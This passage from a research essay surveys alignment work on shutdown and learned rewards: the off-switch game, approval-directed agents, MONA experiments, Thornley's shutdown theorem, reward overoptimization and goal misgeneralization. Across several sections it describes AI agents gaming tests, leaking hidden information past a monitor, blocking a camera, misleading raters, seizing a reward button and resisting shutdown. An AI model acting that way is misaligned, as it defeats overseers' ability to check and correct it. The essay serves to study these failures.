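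Russell's main reply was that the example gives the agent an absurd starting belief, which assigns zero probability to everything people actually want. A sensible design would start with weak beliefs that leave many possibilities open, then narrow them gradually. While it could still learn more, the agent would choose cautious actions and ask permission. Russell also pointed out that watching people is itself an action, and they might object to it, such as when the machine is blocking the train tracks. The agent would therefore have reason to ask before watching, unless it already knew what they would say. If watching is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell didn't see the problem. He added that if an agent's final beliefs were slightly wrong but still gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had, this would probably be far better than they could manage alone.

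Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops deferring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule people can currently state would produce values so far from human ones that optimising them would destroy everything people care about. A perfect rule would produce an agent that nobody needs to stop, but people still couldn't stop it or change the rule.

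Astral Codex Ten concludes that Yudkowsky and Russell disagree about whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence would correct. Yudkowsky's prediction about every known rule goes well beyond what the game can establish. Russell's 99.9% is also hard to rely on, because people would need to know how much value they would lose from an error before giving up the ability to correct it. But Yudkowsky's narrower point follows from the arithmetic. In the game, the robot defers only as long as it believes the person knows something it doesn't, so a mistaken belief can also remove its reason to accept correction.

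It is also unclear how learning from human feedback could produce this kind of uncertainty. A reward model like the one in the Playhouse estimates a single utility for each moment, and the system is trained as if that estimate were correct. Yudkowsky says that nobody knows how to make a modern neural network pursue one goal or another depending on what it later discovers. Russell accepts that this is difficult for systems based purely on deep learning, but thinks future systems may combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program.

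### Approving actions one at a time

In 2014 Paul Christiano, who later worked on the 2017 experiments with human comparisons, proposed approval-directed agents, which don't pursue outcomes. Such an agent estimates, for each action it could take now, how highly its overseer would rate that action after thinking about it at length. It takes the action with the highest expected rating.

An approval-directed agent chooses its next action only by how highly it expects the overseer to rate that action. It therefore loses nothing by stopping, and it blocks the off switch only if it expects the overseer to rate that highly. By contrast, an agent that tries to maximize its total approval over time can have a strong reason to resist shutdown.

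Christiano also expected mistakes to do less harm. If a bored overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent will behave carelessly, but it won't aggressively pursue a distorted version of the overseer's values. But the agent also can't use a good plan if the overseer doesn't see why it is good. In chess, for example, it would make the moves its overseer considers strong.

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that an agent trained on an overseer's approval would still acquire instrumental goals, because the overseer's plans would include them. To train a useful agent, the overseer has to approve of actions because of what they lead to. An overseer who wants berries will approve of whatever seems likely to produce more of them, which might include acquiring better tools and more land. The agent then learns to gather resources, just as it would if it were rewarded for berries.

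Defenders of approval replied on the same forum that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries would disapprove, and the agent would stop. They argued that small errors in a reward can make catastrophic behaviour optimal, while small errors in approval probably won't. Ngo answered that an overseer who notices bad behaviour can also penalise it through a reward. Both sides agreed that training an agent on immediate ratings doesn't guarantee that it will think only about the immediate future.

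In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy give a reason to take Ngo's concern seriously. They note that reward functions, whether people write them or a model learns them, often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. The same could easily be true of approval.

Ngo seems right that approval would bring instrumental goals back. But the agent would mostly pursue instrumental goals that the overseer understands and accepts, which is a large improvement on pursuing any that happen to work. Someone who wants a cup will approve of the robot charging its battery, and perhaps of it buying a spare, but is unlikely to approve of it locking them out of the room with the off switch. Approval gives less protection when each step of a harmful plan looks reasonable, or when the agent can mislead the overseer.

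### What MONA tested

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a related method at Google DeepMind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the reward that follows it. In MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", an action's score is

immediate reward + the overseer's approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The agent can still learn long plans, but training favours only those whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

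Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prevent what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same feedback for both methods so that they differed only in how far ahead they optimized.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The feedback on the tests was based on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

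In the second, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model avoided the penalty but still conveyed nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply and the MONA model's barely changed. The MONA model got about the best score possible without using nationality.

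These two settings had only two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now an old model. The third setting was longer but much simpler. An agent on a small grid with two boxes had to push one into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. The agent could get both boxes into the hole by first pushing one in front of the camera to block its view. The agent gained 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each step, so a second box made up for as many as 100 extra steps, and episodes lasted at most 50.

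Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the results for neural networks from the data that DeepMind released:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored again | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The approval in the table came from an exact calculation of how useful each move would be to an agent that behaved properly, which real overseers don't have. Heath replaced the calculation with a learned model of approval. The best version again never blocked the camera, but it completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, since an agent that usually fails at the task may also be unable to cheat. Heath attributes the failures mostly to too little training, as this version was trained for only 1,536 steps, versus about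 a million in the original experiments.

Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues supports part of Ngo's argument. They had a second, fixed model make the loan decision and used its result as the approval, instead of asking an overseer whether the rewritten application looked good. The first model soon learned to pass on nationality again, even though it was still trained to optimize only one step ahead. Approval prevents this kind of cheating only if it depends on whether a plan looks good beforehand, not on how it turns out. Overseers will often want to see results before they judge, particularly when they don't understand the task well.

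None of these experiments gave an agent an off switch, but disabling one is similar to blocking the camera, since both are early steps that help the agent only through later reward. Farquhar and colleagues proved that in a simple causal model, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all future states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent therefore gains nothing from staying on, but it does gain from making its next action look good to the overseer.

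MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as telling people what they want to hear. It removes an incentive from training but doesn't guarantee what the agent will do, because the agent might acquire long-term goals another way, such as from the character its developers tried to give it.

MONA also rules out brilliant plans that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that top players first thought was a mistake. The researchers considered losing such plans too great a drawback for the systems of early 2025, and proposed MONA for later systems whose behaviour people can no longer check.

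### Feedback at every step

A simpler proposal is to give feedback more often. An agent scored only at the end of a task can reach that score by any route, including disabling the off switch. If people judge every step, they can penalise unwanted steps and reward intended ones, which seems to leave less room for subgoals they would reject.

This does help when an unwanted subgoal requires a step that people can recognise as bad. The Playhouse raters could mark a wrong turn when it happened, so the agent didn't have to work out from a failed task which movement had caused the failure.

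Frequent feedback doesn't make an agent short-sighted. In MONA's first two settings, the ordinary agents also received feedback on each step. They still cheated, because ordinary training adds the rewards together, so an agent can accept a worse score now for a better one later. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this training favours a process that looks good and also gets a high final reward, which can make a bad process harder to detect.

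The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. Suppose a robot receives 0.1 points for each good step, there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off before it starts, and raters take away 1 point if it disables the switch. On a task of 100 steps, the robot can earn 10 points, so disabling the switch gains it 0.5 points on average and loses it 1. On a task of 1,000 steps, it can earn 100 points, so disabling the switch gains it 5 points on average and still loses it 1. The feedback is equally frequent in both cases, but with these numbers the robot has a reason to disable the switch on any task longer than 200 steps.

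Raters could increase the penalty only if they recognised what the robot was doing. On long tasks they often can't tell whether a step is good until much later. An agent that asks for access to another computer may need it for the task or may be preparing to copy itself there, and the request looks the same either way.

Step-by-step feedback can also leave an agent's aim unchanged. Before discounting, the rewards in a Playhouse episode added up to the overall change in utility, so an agent that maximised their sum would have almost the same aim as one scored only at the end. The heavy discounting probably did more than the frequent rewards to prevent long-term scheming.

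Farquhar and colleagues recommend choosing the largest steps that overseers can judge accurately, while keeping them well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable damage. They accept that highly capable agents may need very short steps. When agents on the grid could look further ahead, they tended to perform better but were also more likely to block the camera.

### A theorem about the shutdown button

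MONA and approval are meant to stop an agent from caring about what happens later. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a theorem about when agents that do care will leave a shutdown button alone. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains the theorem and disputes what others conclude from it.

Thornley's agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Preventing lowers the probability of a press without necessarily making it zero. Thornley makes six assumptions:

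- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options are available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of something it likes more.
- It doesn't mind when probability shifts between prospects that it likes equally.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards from them.
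- It doesn't care about interfering with the button in itself, only about what happens afterwards.

From these assumptions, Thornley proves that the agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to an agent, shutting down is worth 4, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, the result is worth 7 on average. Lowering the chance of a press to 10% increases this to 9.4, while raising the chance to 90% reduces it to 4.6, so the agent tries to prevent the press. It would have no reason to interfere if carrying on and shutting down were worth the same to it, but most agents with a job to do will prefer one or the other.

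Thorstad replies with a story about his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. Other things being equal, the dog would prefer to eat the thing, which is an unconditional preference. Its preference for dropping the thing is conditional on its owner's request. Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem describes an agent's unconditional preferences, because nobody in the model has asked the agent to shut down.

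He therefore adds an earlier stage at which a person can ask the agent to stop. The request can change the agent's choice in two ways. One is by changing its beliefs, as in the off-switch game. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 if the agent's plan goes well and −100 if it is disastrous. If the agent puts the chance of disaster at 1%, carrying on is worth 8.9 on average, more than the 4 for shutting down. If an urgent request to stop raises that estimate to 10%, carrying on is worth −1 on average, so the agent prefers to shut down.

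An agent may also care about respecting people's wishes as an end in itself. When told to stop, it will prefer stopping to blocking the button, even if everything afterwards is the same. This preference violates Thornley's sixth assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to that agent.

Thornley had already argued that it would be hard to train agents to dislike interfering with buttons, or to create agents that always do what people want. Thorstad answers that avoiding catastrophe requires much less than perfect obedience. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him. He concludes that the theorem gives little support to fears of catastrophe unless someone also shows that capable agents will be badly confused about people's wishes, or largely indifferent to them, even after an emphatic warning.

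This shifts the burden of proof back to the pessimists, but it doesn't show that training will produce an agent with the right conditional preferences. The reply also works better for an agent that has already received a request than for one that expects to receive one. A dog that always drops things on command may still learn to eat them out of sight. Similarly, an agent that merely prefers not to disobey may do better by making sure nobody makes a request, whereas one that treats requests as useful information has a reason to stay where it can receive them.

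Thornley has also worked with Carissa Cullen and colleagues on training agents that the theorem doesn't cover. These agents are meant to have preferences between courses of events that last equally long, but no preference between longer and shorter ones. In simple grid games where the agents collected coins and could press a button to extend the game, the trained agents chose between the possible lengths almost at random and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

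Thorstad objects that lasting longer is often useful. If pressing the button extended a game from two moves to five, such an agent would press it only about half the time, no matter how many coins it could reach with the extra moves. He thinks this sacrifices a lot for safety, and that people should first find out how likely agents are to resist shutdown.

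## Errors in human feedback and what happens when an agent optimises them

Approval-directed agents, MONA and the off-switch game all rely on people's judgments being good evidence of what those people want. These judgments contain mistakes, and a reward model trained on them learns the mistakes too. Training then favours whatever behaviour scores highest, which may be something the raters or the reward model overrated. An error that has little effect while people are only rating an agent can therefore have a large effect once the agent is trained on their ratings.

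### Raters who misjudge what they see

In 2017, a simulated hand trained on human feedback seemed to grasp an object but had only moved between the object and the camera. The raters saw a flat image from one angle and approved, which unintentionally reinforced the movements that had produced that image. Once the researchers noticed, they added lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

Mistakes in a long answer or a computer program are harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained language models on human preferences with a standard method, then gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People's false positive rate, or how often they accepted a wrong answer, rose by 24.1% on difficult questions and by 18.3% on programming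 problems.

The time limit probably made these figures worse, though paid raters also work quickly. The models are also old, and newer ones may be both more accurate and more persuasive, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's models. AI raters also make mistakes. One often gave a robot full marks for picking up the wrong object.

A made-up example shows why it isn't enough for raters to be accurate on average. Suppose an agent gives three kinds of answer before training:

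| Answer | Share of answers | Raters approve |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 95% |
| Obviously wrong | 35% | 2% |
| Wrong but convincing | 5% | 98% |

The raters judge about 91% of these answers correctly, similar to the Playhouse raters' accuracy. But they approve of the convincing wrong answers at the highest rate. If training continues until the agent gives only those answers, the same raters will judge 2% of its answers correctly. Developers could not predict this drop from the raters' accuracy before training.

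The example also shows when flawed ratings are good enough. If raters approved only 90% of the convincing wrong answers, right answers would score best, and an agent that could find them would learn to give them. The risk is greatest on tasks where the agent can't reliably find the right answer and raters can't reliably check it. Raters can easily see whether a tower of blocks is standing, so the Playhouse was a favourable setting for human feedback.

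### The same choices from different preferences

Developers could try to correct for raters' mistakes by working out what the raters really want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that nobody can work this out from behaviour alone.

One model of a person has two components. The reward function R is what the person wants, and the planner p is everything that turns those wants into actions, including biases, forgetfulness and bad habits. Together they produce the person's policy, p(R). An observer sees the policy and has to infer R from it.

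Suppose someone always takes the chipped cup from the shelf and leaves the undamaged one. At least three explanations fit:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Chipped cups | Always takes the best option |
| Undamaged cups | Always takes the worst option |
| Nothing in particular | Takes the chipped cup regardless |

All three predict the same choice every time, so watching for longer doesn't help tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if the observer knows the person's policy perfectly, any reward function is compatible with it, given a suitable planner. Without an assumption about the planner, an agent trying to serve this person can't rule out falling short of the best result by at least half as much as the worst possible policy would.

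Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. If the explanation is that a person wants nothing and just behaves this way, the program is hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account of the person's wishes and biases needs a longer program. Reversing both parts of that account, so that the person wants the opposite and always chooses badly, adds almost nothing to the length. This part of the result is less rigorous than the rest, because program length depends on the programming language, and they can only argue that it holds for reasonable languages.

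A rater's choice between two clips is also behaviour, so the result applies to human feedback. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem in 2017 by assuming that raters tend to choose the clip they find better, apart from random errors. This assumption rules out the absurd explanations, but it also treats every systematic mistake as a preference. If raters choose the fake grasp over an honest attempt 80% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the fake grasp a utility that is higher by ln 4, or about 1.4. More comparisons of the same kind make this estimate more precise without correcting the mistake.

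People can tell each other's wishes from their mistakes, and they often agree about which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about how others think, and propose building such assumptions into the learning process. A language model may already have learned many of them from text. It could plausibly guess that a rater who approved the fake grasp would have rejected it if they had seen it from another angle. So the theorem doesn't make learning people's preferences hopeless, but a learned objective always depends partly on assumptions the data can't supply, which people have to write down or trust a model to have learned.

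### When a step towards the goal becomes the goal

Raters can also mislead an agent without making a mistake. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables, when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

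The paper's main example has three states and shows how much damage a small confusion of this kind can do. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which has a reward of 0. From there it can try to reach an instrumental goal. Each attempt has a reward of −1 and succeeds with a small probability ε. Once at the instrumental goal, the agent can stay there indefinitely or move to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M. After the terminal goal, it returns to the common state.

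For example, a robot might have the job of changing light bulbs. Usually all the bulbs work and the robot waits. When one fails, it climbs a ladder in the hall, getting in everybody's way, and then fits a new bulb.

Suppose the learned reward is correct everywhere except on the ladder, where it gives the robot M/20 instead of −1. The error looks minor, since the reward for a new bulb is still 20 times as large. Marklund and colleagues use M = 20 and ε = 1/15 in one illustration. If we keep their M, the mistaken reward is 1, but suppose bulbs fail less often, with ε = 1/50. A robot that does its job then waits 50 steps on average and spends one step on the ladder and one fitting the bulb, so each cycle averages 52 steps.

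| Behaviour | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Never climb the ladder | 0 | 0 |
| Change each bulb as it fails | (−1 + 20)/52 = 0.37 | (1 + 20)/52 = 0.40 |
| Climb the ladder and stay there | −1 | 1 |

Staying on the ladder earns more than twice as much learned reward as changing bulbs, so the robot climbs up once and never comes down. Its true reward is −1 per step, which is the worst possible result in this example and worse than doing nothing. Making the bulbs more important doesn't help if the mistaken reward stays at a twentieth of M, because the scores for both behaviours grow together.

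The result depends on how rarely the robot can reach its real goal. If bulbs failed so often that ε was 1/10, a cycle would take 12 steps and changing bulbs would earn 21/12 = 1.75 per step by the learned reward, so the robot would do its job and nobody would notice the error. With a mistaken reward of M/20, the robot stays on the ladder only when ε is below 1/19.

Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for this three-state example. The value of a state is the reward an agent can expect to follow from it, relative to the agent's long-run average. If a learned reward mixes any fixed proportion of value, however small, into the true reward, then the agent stays at the instrumental goal when M is large enough and ε is small enough.

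They also show how ordinary comparisons could produce this mixture. Someone comparing two short clips will probably prefer the one that seems to be leading to a good outcome, such as a clip of a robot with its foot on the ladder. But the 2017 method assumes that raters score only what happens in the clip. If raters take full account of what comes next and compare single-step clips, then with unlimited data the reward model learns each state's value rather than its reward. In the three-state example, this gives the worst possible result for any ε between 0 and 1, as long as M is above a threshold. With ε = 1/50 the threshold is about 1.02, so nearly any goal worth pursuing is enough. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

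Something similar has happened in practice. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which agents played Atari games using learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must cross a ladder to collect a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. In Private Eye, another agent walked back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding, because this increased its learned reward even though it scored no points. Both failures were harmless, and a developer who saw them would know something was wrong.

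This problem has a fairly good remedy when people know which parts of the feedback are about progress. The Playhouse agent's reward was the change in utility, so a robot trained that way would earn something for climbing the ladder, nothing for staying there, and more for fitting the bulb. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that designers can add hints about progress without changing which behaviour is best, if they construct the hints correctly. Another option is to treat raters' choices as judgments of how each action compares with the best one available. Knox and colleagues noted in 2024 that this also preserves the best behaviour, but found that agents did poorly when the learned judgments were only approximately right.

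In the instrumental convergence argument, an agent gathers resources because they help with its goal, and has no reason to gather any that don't. Feedback can remove this limit by making an instrumental goal part of the objective. For example, people approve when a robot charges its battery because a charged battery is useful. If the reward model learns that charging is good in itself, the robot has a reason to keep charging when no task requires it, and doesn't have to work out that charging is useful.

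Marklund and colleagues apply this to shutdown. Suppose people want an agent to shut down, and they reward each step it takes towards doing so. The agent may then keep taking such steps but never shut down, since shutting down would end the rewards.

How dangerous this is depends on which steps raters approve of. They might well approve of an office agent getting access to another account or asking for a larger budget if this helps with the current task. Account access and money are closer than a charged battery to the resources people worry about.

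### Raters as a target

In the cases so far, the agent can benefit from the raters' errors without affecting their judgments. An agent that keeps learning its objective while it acts may also be able to influence what it learns.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, imagine a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The answer settles which career the child will want. Banking is easier and gives a reward of 10, while medicine gives 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child does better by asking the mother, and so chooses a goal while appearing to learn it. This is true even if asking her takes 1 point off the reward for either career, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1.

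They tested this with a simple learning agent on a small grid that contained both parents, some money and a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent had enough practice to learn this. But until it asked, the rules gave each career a 50% weight, so taking the money earned 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step). Asking would have reduced the money's value to nothing, so the agent learned to take the money without asking. Judged by the parents' answer, it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9 by going straight for the stethoscope.

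The agent in the off-switch game had a reason to consult the person because the person knew the value u of its plan, and that value was fixed. Here the adviser's answer creates the goal, so the agent has a reason to choose whom it asks, or not to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control, so that asking can reveal the goal but not change it.

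They also show how to give any learning process this property. Suppose people tell an agent to maximise whatever goal they write on a note an hour from now. The agent could write the note itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the goal they would have written had they never switched it on, it would gain nothing by forging the note. On the grid, agents that used a similar rule, based on what the mother would say if asked, went straight to the correct object.

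The rule is much harder to apply outside a grid, because somebody has to define what counts as asking, who counts as a parent, and what would have happened otherwise before the agent starts. Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the agent can almost certainly steer that process. Many supporters of instruction-following want people to be able to change an agent's goal along the way.

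Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that the problem goes beyond the choice of adviser. They consider an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. When people send it a reward to show that something in the world satisfies them, it has to work out what that is. It may conclude that they are satisfied by the sending of the reward itself.

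For example, suppose a person presses a button whenever the robot has cleaned the kitchen. The robot might conclude that a clean kitchen is good or that a press of the button is good, and ordinary training is consistent with both ideas. If it ever presses the button itself while the kitchen is dirty, it will get a reward, which is evidence against the first idea. It can never observe evidence against the second, because every reward follows a press. A robot that believes the second idea has a reason to take control of the button and keep people away from it.

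In an article for The Decoder, the researchers concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. That conclusion requires an agent that can defeat anyone who tries to take back the button and that pursues whatever it believes produces reward. Turner has argued that training need not create an agent that pursues reward in this way. Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including short-sighted agents like MONA's and agents that imitate people, but they have concerns about each. Their argument is a good reason not to build an agent that plans far ahead to maximise a reward signal, but it is much weaker evidence about agents that were trained with rewards and may have learned to care about something else.

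### How much optimisation a reward model can take

A reward model can fail even if its raters never make a mistake, because it has to extrapolate to cases they didn't judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how this affects language models as training continues.

The researchers needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. It made 100,000 comparisons, and much smaller reward models were trained to predict its choices. The researchers then optimised policies against the small models and tracked the large model's score for the results, which they treated as the true reward.

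They also measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is to give that answer than the old one was. If d is the square root of this quantity, the true reward after reinforcement learning closely followed

true reward = d(a − b ln d)

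where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model, and the original policy scores 0. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the curve looks like this:

| Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.51 |

Training improves the policy until d is about 2.7, then starts to make it worse. At about 7.4 the policy is no better than it was before training, and beyond that it is worse. The small reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so anyone who watched only that score would think the policy was steadily improving.

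Better reward models postpone the decline. In these experiments, as reward models got larger, *a* stayed roughly the same and *b* fell. In the formula, halving *b* to 0.25 moves the peak from 2.7 to about 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to about 5. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing.

Reassuringly, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same distance, although Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner. The comparison covered only two sizes, both small by current standards, and both policies could only write answers.

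Some newer methods train a policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, but this doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula describes these methods well. Less capable models relied more on simple features such as answer length, and correcting for length did not stop the decline.

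Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable improvement depends on the amount of feedback. If M is now the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that developers allow, the improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

Allowing more change than about ln M is therefore useless or harmful, and ln M grows very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √ln M by only 40%. Doubling √ln M from its value at 600 comparisons would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion.

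The researchers tested the part of the rule about data, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of a human. As they increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the best true reward followed the predicted curve closely, and it still followed it fairly well when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the judgments. A curve based on ln M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but feedback clearly had diminishing returns. They selected the best of many existing answers rather than training new policies, and they haven't tested the rule with human raters.

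All these experiments measure the gap between a reward model and its judge. If the judge is wrong, as people were in the study by Wen and colleagues, the true reward in the formula is itself a flawed measure of what people actually want. The agent could then start to get worse at providing that before the curve peaks.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how bad the result could be when an extremely capable agent has a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. In one example, an agent manages software for a power grid and gets a higher reward for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator that tests its code, and the grid becomes vulnerable to a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent could not have done this, because nobody would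 have accepted its code.

They define a catastrophe as a result below some threshold, which is no higher than what an agent could achieve without knowing anything. To stay above it, they prove, the objective must contain at least

D/p

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking the most achievable outcome. D depends on how far the threshold is above what an agent with an arbitrary goal would achieve. On a scale where the best outcome is worth 1, a threshold of 0.5 and an arbitrary result of about 0.001 make D roughly 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

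Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger than half a megabyte. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. This estimate assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the others. Real preferences have more structure. Someone who objects to a blackout in one city will object to a blackout in the next, and a reward model built on a language model starts out with this information. The proof shows what could go wrong, but not that any real objective contains too little information.

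### Fresh feedback, limits and help for raters

The theorem covers only fixed objectives, so one remedy is to keep updating the objective. Fresh feedback works well when the reward model is wrong and the raters are right. The agent finds behaviour that the reward model scores too highly, raters see it and mark it down, and the next reward model is better. The second round of tower building in the Playhouse worked this way. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could also ask people about outcomes it is unsure of, but they leave to future work the question of when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe.

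New judgments don't help if the raters repeat the same mistake, such as approving of the fake grasp. Continual feedback also means that the agent's actions can influence its future objective, which Armstrong and colleagues warned about. Working in rounds, as the Playhouse team did, is probably safer. If the reward model stays fixed while the agent trains, training doesn't reward the agent for influencing the next set of judgments. The agent may still learn behaviour that happens to mislead the raters.

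Another remedy is to limit how far training can move the policy from where it started. Marklund and colleagues show that this can work in principle. Under a mild condition, however little information about people's wishes an objective is allowed to contain, some objective within that limit, optimised to some level, does better than an agent that knows nothing about those wishes. Developers can't learn from this result which level to choose. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original policy had much the same effect as stopping early, and it didn't improve the true reward at any given distance from that policy. They warned that this finding could depend on details of their training.

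To stop at the peak, developers need to know the true reward, which they can estimate only by asking raters again. Limiting how far the trained policy moves from the original also doesn't limit the harm it can do. Suppose the original policy would disable its off switch once in 10,000 episodes, and training changes nothing except that the agent now does so every time. The KL divergence is ln 10,000, or about 9.2. Ignoring constants, the formula from Aouad and colleagues would allow about ln 300,000, or 12.6, for their largest set of comparisons. The agent could therefore stay within a reasonable limit and still make the change that people most wanted to prevent.

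AI systems could also help raters notice more errors. A person with ten minutes may not find the fault in a program, but if an assistant supplies an input that makes the program fail, the person can run it and see. Wen and colleagues call for more research on helping raters. Help is more trustworthy when people can check it, because an assistant that only argues that an answer is wrong may have learned from the same kind of feedback to be convincing even when it is wrong.

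*Reward hacking from a causal perspective* proposes letting raters judge an agent's internal reasoning as well as its behaviour, using tools that analyse the network. If the tools showed that the agent was planning to manipulate a rater, the rater could lower its reward. This might have exposed the simulated hand's trick from any camera angle, provided the network contained a recognisable plan. But the agent would also be trained on those ratings, so it could improve its score either by giving up the manipulation or by representing it in a way the tools don't detect.

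## Whether an agent trained on feedback comes to want what its overseers want

Even if raters never made a mistake and the reward model reproduced their judgments exactly, the agent might still learn the wrong goal. Two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every training situation earn the same reward, so the feedback does not determine which one the agent learns.

Suppose the owner of a household robot inspects every room it tidies and rates the work accurately. A robot that wants what the owner wants will tidy the rooms. So will a robot that wants high ratings, because tidy rooms are the only way to get them, and a robot that wants clear surfaces, because the owner has always liked clear surfaces. After a year of perfect scores, the owner can't tell from the ratings which kind of robot they have. The difference appears only when something changes, such as when the owner spreads papers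 over the desk on purpose, goes away for a month, or leaves the rating app open on the kitchen table.

Better ratings can't help here, because the ratings are already perfect. More varied situations might.

### Keys, chests and coins

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem. In one of its games, an agent collects keys in a maze and uses each one to open a chest. It receives reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test the ratio was reversed, which made half the keys useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys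 it was already carrying.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of this game with a limit of 128 steps, and compares the true goal with one that rewards keys as well as chests. Suppose each object takes 10 steps to reach, and that the agent with the second goal collects all the keys first:

| Level | Agent that wants chests | Agent that wants keys as well |
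|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 chests in 60 steps | 3 chests in 60 steps |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 chests in 60 steps | 2 chests before time runs out |

An agent that trains only on the first kind of level gets the same reward with either goal. On the second kind of level, an agent that wants keys spends 100 steps collecting them and doesn't have time for the third chest.

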